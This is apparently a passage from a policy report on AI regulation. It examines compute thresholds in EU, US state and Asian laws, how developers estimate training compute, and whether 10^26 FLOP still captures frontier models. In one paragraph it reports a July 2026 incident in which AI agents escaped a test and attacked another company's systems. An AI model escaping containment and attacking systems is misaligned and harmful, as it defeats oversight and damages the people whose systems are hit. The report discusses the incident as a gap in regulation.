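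Because no statute defines the class, the institute can look at a small model as soon as it has reason for concern. It can also change its tests without waiting for Parliament. But as with voluntary testing in the United States, a company can refuse to take part. A company can also allow too little time for thorough testing, or release the model even if the results are bad.

### Japan, Brazil and Vietnam

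Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. Park describes it as a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance and cooperation with industry. Companies are expected to cooperate with official policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The law has no fines and does not define a class of powerful models that could be subject to testing duties.

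Brazil's AI bill comes closer to the EU's approach. The Senate approved it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies was still reviewing it when Park wrote in 2026. The Senate's text defines general-purpose AI by its large training datasets and wide range of tasks. It adds duties for systems that pose systemic risk, meaning a potential for significant harm to fundamental rights. Before putting such a system on the market, the developer would have to document both its tests for foreseeable risks and any risks it could not remove.

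Brazil therefore has a definition, a stricter class and a duty to document tests, but no compute threshold linking them. A developer planning a training run could not tell from the run's size whether the stricter duties would apply. The regulator would have to decide what counts as significant harm or leave that judgment to companies.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, mainly by the harm their use could cause. This makes it closer to Korea's rules on high-impact uses than to the EU's rules on systemic-risk models.

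### What each approach gains and gives up

| | Early warning | Certainty for developers | Coverage of small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Article 32 | Weak, since documents can arrive after release | High below 10^26; low above it | None |
| China's service rules | Before public launch, but not before internal use | Fairly high for public chatbots; lower for other services | Good, if the public can use them |
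| UK testing | Potentially months before release, if the company agrees | High, since there is no duty to test | Good, if the institute chooses them and the company agrees |

The approaches also require different expertise from the state. Chinese officials can compare most test results with a fixed pass mark, which suits a system that handles hundreds of services. The UK institute examines far fewer models, but it needs staff who can invent tests for abilities that nobody has measured.

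Korean officials have to judge whether a system is state of the art and how widely it could cause harm, and then interpret the developer's documents. Korea is building its capacity to do this. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes how the country's AI Safety Institute is setting up a national system for safety evaluation.

South Korea's government plans to spend less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust next year, compared with more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026).

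Korea could make better use of its experts by turning the compute threshold into a presumption, as the EU has done. Officials would then have to examine the other two conditions only when a developer contested them. Dangerous systems below the threshold would still not be covered unless Korea also gave officials the power to designate them.

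## What counts as training compute, and who must count it?

Developers have to work out for themselves whether a model crosses a compute threshold. They estimate how many operations a training run took and decide which other computations that contributed to the model belong in the total. The EU has published detailed guidance on both points, while the US state laws specify much less.

### Two ways to estimate the total

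The first method uses the model's design. For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so Erben, Negele and colleagues count only the active parameters for these models. When they tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation.

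The second method uses the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve. Chips often wait for data or for one another, so utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia H100s for 370,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

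A chip's peak speed is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally. A developer that trained in 8-bit format but mistakenly entered the 16-bit peak speed would report about half the true total.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 sets of estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that providers report both figures and that regulators average them. They specify a geometric mean in the main text and a harmonic mean in the annex, but for a typical difference between the figures, the choice changes the result by only about 1%.

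The Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. Within that margin, a provider could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it actually used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

### A model that crosses both thresholds

Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, trains a new model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

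6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Larkspur can check this against its chip records. It used 25,000 H100s for 84 days (about 7.26 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

25,000 × (7.26 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the US state threshold of 10^26. Larkspur then uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the US state threshold too.

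Post-training used to take too little compute to make such a difference. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added about 1% to the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. By contrast, post-training took roughly 20% of the compute for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team estimated that the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months.

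Larkspur's final total is only 2% above the US threshold, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on which operations count. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and then learns from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns once from everything it generates, a quarter of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used for reinforcement learning is spent generating answers. Without that quarter, the total would be 9.45 × 10^25, below the US threshold. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but does not specify whether this includes generating the answers. It probably does, since the model could not learn this way without them.

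### The general rules

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute includes computation from activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose a narrower test. A provider would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Unless the regulator asked, providers would not have to track in detail techniques that together used less than 20% of total compute. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption.

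AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second part of the test is needed. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move, but only about 10^11 to learn from it. A count limited to parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

The two approaches treat the hard cases as follows.

| Computation | Commission guidelines | Joint Research Centre study |
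|---|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Writing public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out |
| Running a teacher to train a student | No specific rule; probably count | Count |
| Training a reward model | Leave out | Leave out, unless the two models train each other |
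| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merging several versions of a model | Count the training behind all of them | Count shared training once, then add each version's own |
| Answering users' questions | Leave out | Leave out |

The Commission applies its broad count only to the 10^25 threshold. Providers count only the compute that directly updates parameters when they apply the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose. If a company uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model and 4 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data, the model stays below 10^23.

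### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data generated by an AI model. Under the Commission's rule for private data, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

Generating synthetic training data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose Larkspur's model generates 10 trillion tokens and the company keeps the best 1 trillion. Generating all 10 trillion takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a model of the same size on the selected tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24.

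If Larkspur published the synthetic data, it could exclude the compute used to generate it from its training total. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The exemption gives a company just above the threshold a reason to publish, though its competitors could then use the data too.

Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data even when it is private, because a company can store it and train other models on it, as with any other dataset. They also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it. These arguments are reasonable, but as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, so the Commission would find it hard to leave it out.

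The rule is hard to apply when the data comes from another company's model. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, an unusually high share. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. A provider in that position can count the tokens it received but has to guess how much compute each one took.

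Some developers also use models to build whole practice environments. For Kimi K2, models produced tools, tasks and marking schemes for post-training. The Commission's general rule seems to cover the compute this takes, but its guidelines give no example of it, so two careful providers could reach different totals.

### Teacher and reward models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher", which can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

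The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher model. Its guidelines do not specifically mention the compute the teacher uses to make predictions for the student model, but the general rule suggests that providers should count it.

Suppose Larkspur uses its 400-billion-parameter model to teach a 40-billion-parameter student model, and both process the same 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's predictions take another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much, because the teacher is ten times larger. If Larkspur counts the predictions, the student's total is 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold; otherwise, it is below.

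Reward models score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train them, even though Epoch AI notes that developers may generate millions of answers for that training. Erben and colleagues also leave it out in most cases, but would count the training of both models if each learns from the other. They would also count the compute used to run a finished reward model.

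Running a second model sometimes adds so little compute that it can be ignored. Erben and colleagues examine Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers trained it to prefer better answers by comparing it with an earlier version of itself. That stage, including the comparison, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute.

### Experiments, merged models and everyday use

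Providers can leave out of the count experiments that only teach their staff something, such as a research project that leads to a more efficient training method. They can also leave out a failed attempt to create synthetic data if they discard the results. The Commission also excludes evaluations and red-teaming, so extra safety testing cannot push a model over the threshold.

Developers who count training compute from chip records may need to subtract repeated calculations. To save memory, they sometimes delete intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they recalculate all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token, but only six count towards training compute.

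Merging combines the parameters of several models into one. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with another 10^24 each, and merges them. Each version alone totals 9 × 10^24, but the merged model totals 1.1 × 10^25 and crosses the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues accept this method of counting but note that merging usually adds less capability than the extra compute would suggest.

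Erben and colleagues recommend a more lenient rule for a company that builds a mixture of experts from existing models: count only the compute used to train the largest one. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Commission's wording appears to require the sum, 10^26. They admit that a company could use their rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, so the Commission's approach is harder to evade.

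Training compute includes the computation a model does on practice problems during reinforcement learning, but not the computation it does in everyday use, even if it reasons about a user's question for an hour.

### Modifications and distillation in US state law

SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. But its definition of a frontier model gives no estimation formula or error margin, and does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Larkspur could therefore reasonably calculate different totals for the EU and California.

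California's law also has separate tests for a modified model and the company that modifies it. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, whether a company is a frontier developer depends on the compute that the company itself uses or intends to use. Suppose Larkspur publishes its model and another company fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations. The result still seems to be a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But the second company does not seem to be a frontier developer, because its own compute is far below 10^26 operations.

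A distilled student is a new model, not a modified version of its teacher, so its compute count under SB 53 probably starts at zero. The first version of New York's RAISE Act partly closed this gap by covering models distilled with more than $5 million of compute, but that clause has since been removed. On Clark's 2024 assumptions, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations before allowing for failed runs, or roughly a fourteenth of 10^26.

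Applying that clause required knowing only whether the teacher was a frontier model and what the student cost, so nobody had to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count as the student's.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

In the EU, the provider must count the training compute. The provider is normally the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. If a consortium develops the model, the coordinator is usually the provider. A website that only hosts the model for download is not a provider.

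Sometimes the provider did not train the model. A developer outside the EU may clearly prohibit the use of its model there. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the provider. The company may then have to estimate the compute for a training run it knows little about.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. It made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the company uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead.

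| Original model | Original training compute | Modifier becomes the provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's finished model | 1.02 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| A small general-purpose model | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| A systemic-risk model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Any other general-purpose model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A company that modifies Larkspur's model without knowing how much compute was used to train it would therefore become a provider at about a tenth of the usual level, so it has good reason to ask Larkspur for the figure.

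When a modifier becomes a provider, its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and carry out its own evaluations. In its general FAQ, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases.

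The one-third test can miss important changes. A company might remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the original compute, which could greatly increase the risk. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the test is only indicative, but the company would have little warning.

The test can also leave nobody clearly responsible for a model above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so under the test the second company is not a provider, and the first company did not make the modified version. This gap can arise whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

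### Who can check a secret figure?

On request, EU providers must give the AI Office technical documentation that includes their training compute, training time and energy use. California's SB 53 does not require developers to include training compute in their public transparency reports. Unless a developer publishes the figure, outsiders have to estimate it, and even the state may need an investigation to obtain the records.

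Erben and colleagues describe several ways to check a declared compute figure. The simplest is to compare an estimate based on the model's design with one based on the chips used to train it. The two can differ by a factor of two even when a company reports honestly, but a tenfold gap would suggest that something is wrong. A company could still deceive officials by falsifying both sets of records so that they match.

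Energy use provides a third estimate. Larkspur's pre-training run took 50.4 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would have used about 71 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and a bill for half that amount would need explaining.

Cloud companies' billing records would be more independent evidence, but they give only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A developer can also split its training among several cloud companies or use its own data centres. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would often need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation.

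Officials could also look for models that perform surprisingly well for their declared compute. This requires no confidential records, but it cannot prove that a company lied, because better data or training methods could produce the same result.

Training runs that a company never declared are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Governments could also map large computing clusters using chip sales, public announcements and satellite images. A cluster's size shows only that its owner could have trained a large model, so officials would still need records or a whistleblower to establish that the owner did.

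## Does training compute still pick out the models that most need evaluation?

Even when a developer counts every operation correctly, a compute threshold can miss a model that needs evaluation or cover one whose abilities are unsurprising. There is now good evidence that the US state threshold of 10^26 operations misses some of the most capable models. Forecasts from 2025 also suggest that by the end of 2028, both this threshold and the EU's threshold of 10^25 will cover many more models than they did when lawmakers chose them.

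### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. AI companies usually keep this information secret. Anthropic published it in an article by its chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and in a post by another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish accepted that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue too important for secrecy.

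Anthropic did not name the models or give a total for any of them, and its statement covers only released models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's article included results for three unreleased models. The strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scored 179.4. The training compute of the unreleased models is unknown.

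In the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed that the disclosed totals include post-training. The disclosure would mean much less if they covered only pre-training, because reinforcement learning could then have taken some of the models past 10^26. It is less clear whether the totals include computation such as generating private synthetic data, which the European Commission counts. The same models could therefore have higher totals under the Commission's method.

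The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that the models below that threshold include several versions of Opus 4. The disclosure therefore shows that the threshold misses some frontier models, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic's best model is among them.

Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心, he thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it put no limits on its research. Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a company that never started a larger run would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need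 it for experiments and synthetic data. But a company can use a huge amount of compute on this work without any of its models crossing the threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish cites the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company's systems. He thinks the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone, IT之家 reports. Similar attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies led Governor Newsom to bring together the experts behind California's November report, according to CalMatters.

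The compute threshold is only one reason California's SB 53 might not apply to such a case. If the model behind the agents used less than 10^26 FLOP, its developer had no duty to report the incident. But even if the model was above the threshold, a break-in that injured nobody is probably reportable only if the model also deceived its developer. To cover the incident reliably, lawmakers would have to change both the threshold and the definition of an incident. The November report's proposal that companies report any loss of control would change the definition.

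### Better methods

Kaplan attributes the low totals to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Developers have found better ways to choose data, design models and train them, so the same number of operations now produces a more capable model.

Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss are consistent with this. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. The loss fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and later to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the fall, because it begins after Anthropic measures this loss. More compute could explain part of it, especially if Mythos and Fable are among the models above 10^26.

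Nesov gives a rough example of how better methods can bring a dangerous ability below a compute threshold. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and newer methods make each operation three times as effective. A developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP. The state laws would not cover it, because they apply only to models trained with "more than 10^26" FLOP. Both numbers are Nesov's guesses, but similar ones could have the same effect.

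Progress also seems to be getting faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that, in the two years to December 2025, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. METR later investigated progress inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

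Anthropic's own measurements support that explanation. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost none at the start of the year (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

Developers now get a growing share of their models' abilities from computation other than pre-training, and nobody has a reliable way to convert this into an equivalent amount of pre-training. In its 2025 article with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI therefore doubts that lowering compute thresholds from time to time would be enough for governments to keep up, though it says this would work if better pre-training methods were the only change.

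### Reinforcement learning

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and the total number of operations was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Reinforcement learning made that total less reliable, because a relatively small amount of computation at that stage can greatly improve a model's reasoning.

Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, on the assumption that o1 is GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. That training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering.

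Using the same compute for more pre-training would have achieved very little. When the exponent b in the scaling law for loss is 0.05, 10% more compute removes about 0.5% of the error that compute can reduce.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved similarly, from 10% on a 2024 mathematics contest when reinforcement learning began to 71% after 8,000 steps. This stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A law that adds the two stages together gives every operation the same weight, so it would count only an increase of about 20% in compute, even though the score rose sevenfold. However, developers cannot skip pre-training, because reinforcement learning needs a strong base model.

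Newer models can also use less pre-training compute than the weaker models they replace. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, even though its pre-training took less compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Each earlier GPT release had used roughly a hundred times as much pre-training compute as the one before, a rate that would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP.

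### What Kaplan's comparisons show

Kaplan's article makes a similar argument about pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested companies use as a shared limit. Pretraining loss is the error in a model's text predictions before reinforcement learning, and it is related to training compute but differs from it. 机器之心 reports these figures from the article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
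|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses can be compared only within each company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them on different scales. Among OpenAI's models, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. The three Claude models have the same loss, but the last scores more than ten points higher than the first.

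These figures show how far capability can rise when the underlying pretrained model barely changes. They do not directly test a compute threshold, because a threshold counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect. That extra compute would raise a model's total, but for a model like o1 it was probably a small fraction of the total.

The link between pre-training and capability may be weak partly for temporary reasons. Transformer explains that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. The company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments, and reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and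 GPT-5.2, but began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki thinks this improvement is important. He writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as the company's models reached losses below 0.8. So a strong pretrained model still seems very important, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a developer can get one through better methods as well as through a larger training run.

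### Distillation and following the leader

Distillation, in which a larger model helps train a smaller one, has become standard practice at leading companies because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 with help from a larger model called Behemoth. Distillation keeps the small model's own compute total low, but Epoch AI points out that counting only that model's training leaves out most of the computation that determined what it could learn.

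This may explain some of Anthropic's low totals. Nesov speculates that one version of Opus learned partly from the larger Mythos. If so, that version's total could be below 10^26 only because it leaves out the compute used to train Mythos. Anthropic has not said whether this happened.

Companies can also learn from their competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation helps them keep up, as does copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. Copying saves them from having to find out what works themselves and lets them do more with the same compute. A follower's model could therefore match last year's frontier model with a fraction of the training compute.

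### Computation at the time of use

Even a perfect count of training compute would leave out the compute a model uses after training, when people run it. By writing out more reasoning, or trying several approaches and picking the best, a model can solve problems it fails to solve at the first attempt.

The finished model of Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, uses 400 billion parameters for each token. A 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If a user lets the model work through a million tokens on a hard problem, it uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times more. The model's training compute is 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP in both cases.

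Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better when it could use tools, without further training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes the underlying model much more useful by connecting it to outside software and databases.

The EU's Code of Practice partly deals with this by requiring companies to test a model with the tools and computing time that a malicious user might have. But the requirement covers only models in the systemic-risk class. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that becomes dangerous when it runs for hours with good tools enters that class only if the Commission designates it.

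### How many models will cross the thresholds?

A compute threshold that misses important models can still cover too many others. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. They fit their three-step forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

1. Project the total. They expect the compute used for AI worldwide to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.

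2. Set aside a share for training. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users and to research.

3. Divide that share among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They assume that later years will follow a similar pattern.

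Dividing the total compute in each size group by the average compute per model then gives an estimate of the number of models. In 2023 the group nearest to Gemini Ultra received about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If models in that group averaged 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, there would have been about six.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models each year, and assumes that the other training runs are spread out below the largest much as they were in the past.

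| Date | Source | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Count cited by Kumar and Manning | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI's forecast | Not given | About 30; from 10 to 80 in other scenarios |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning's forecast | 165; 90% range 103 to 306 | 81; 90% range 45 to 148 |
| Start of 2030 | Epoch AI's forecast | Not given | 235; from 61 to 528 in other scenarios |

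If the forecast for the EU threshold of 10^25 is right, the number of models above it will grow more than fivefold in under four years. The policy group Pour Demain wants the AI Office to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would then be about one person per model above the threshold.

Kumar and Manning warn that these are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Some models will never be on sale there, and the rules might discourage companies from releasing others. Kumar and Manning were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose, though the Commission's guidelines have since included many of them. The number of regulated models could also be higher than their forecast suggests, because it leaves out modified versions of existing models.

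The forecasts are probably too low, especially for a threshold far behind the frontier, because the database over-represents models that are famous, expensive or widely used. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable enough to include.

Nobody seems to have published a count for late 2026 to check these forecasts against, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that an accurate one would be hard to produce. Nesov estimated that the first Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks that several were below 10^26. Other outside estimates could be wrong by as much. If companies besides Anthropic have also kept their totals down, the number of models above 10^26 may be closer to Epoch AI's low scenario of about ten.

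### Does a filter need to be accurate?

Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute by arguing that a first filter can be crude as long as closer evaluation follows. Their argument is still partly convincing, and Epoch AI accepts much of it, citing the same practical advantages of compute.

But the argument was always weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to examine. Missing such a model is the more serious kind of mistake, and Anthropic's disclosure is about that mistake.

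Even after the disclosure, a compute threshold can still exclude the vast number of small models that nobody needs to examine, since there is no sign that anyone can build a frontier model with 10^22 FLOP. But 10^26 FLOP has become an unreliable way to tell the leading models from those just behind them. When backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements based on monitoring compute, Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need.

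A lower threshold would restore some coverage. Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish says the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs, though he admits he cannot see their figures. Anthropic's support for a rule that would cover more of its own models is still some evidence of good faith.

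Lowering the threshold in this way should increase the number of models covered by a smaller proportion over time, as more models pass both thresholds. In April 2025, about 15 times as many models were above 10^25 as above 10^26. On Kumar and Manning's central forecasts, that ratio will fall to only about two by the end of 2028.

But the benefit would not last, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. On the earlier estimate, that compute falls tenfold in about two and a half years. At twice that pace, it would take 15 months. A lower threshold would also do little about a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or a model that becomes dangerous only when it runs with a great deal of compute.

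### California's 10^26 and the EU's 10^25

The evidence most undermines the fixed threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report only for its frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It could release one of the world's most capable models below that threshold and have no legal duty to publish anything about its tests. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but another company might not. The FRONTIER Act would bring the same problem into federal law, since it uses the same threshold and lets officials raise it but not lower it.

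The EU's presumption at 10^25 has held up better. Anthropic has not said how many of its models are above that level, but McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to cover more of them, which suggests that many are. A provider whose model is above the threshold but no longer impressive can try to rebut the presumption with poor benchmark results, so covering the model needlessly creates paperwork and takes up some of the AI Office's time.

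The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP can still cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 128 on Epoch AI's index. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025, scores 145 but is probably below the threshold. It uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would have needed about 76 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly five times as many as Llama. The Commission could designate the Qwen model, but only if it decided that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models.

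Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the case for raising the EU threshold to 10^26, which Heim, Erben, Negele and Sevilla recommended in 2025 to remove older models from the class. If the Commission raised it now, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would probably fall below it, and the Commission would have to designate the important ones individually.

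## What other triggers are there, and who may move the line?

Lawmakers who doubt that training compute is still a good way to identify the right models can use a different measure, add a second test, or let an official change the compute threshold. Each choice affects which developers must evaluate their models and how early they learn that they must.

### Four things a law can measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the working group Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, sorts possible triggers by what they measure.

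| What the law measures | Possible test for AI | Similar rule in another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US companies with ten or fewer employees need not keep certain injury records |
| The cost of development | Training compute, or its price | Chemical plants need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
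| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny |

The group would start from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups could exempt small companies, while one worried about misuse could look at how models perform on tests of the relevant abilities. Lawmakers should then ask when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Test results come only after training and user numbers only after release, which is too late for some duties, such as those on handling training data.

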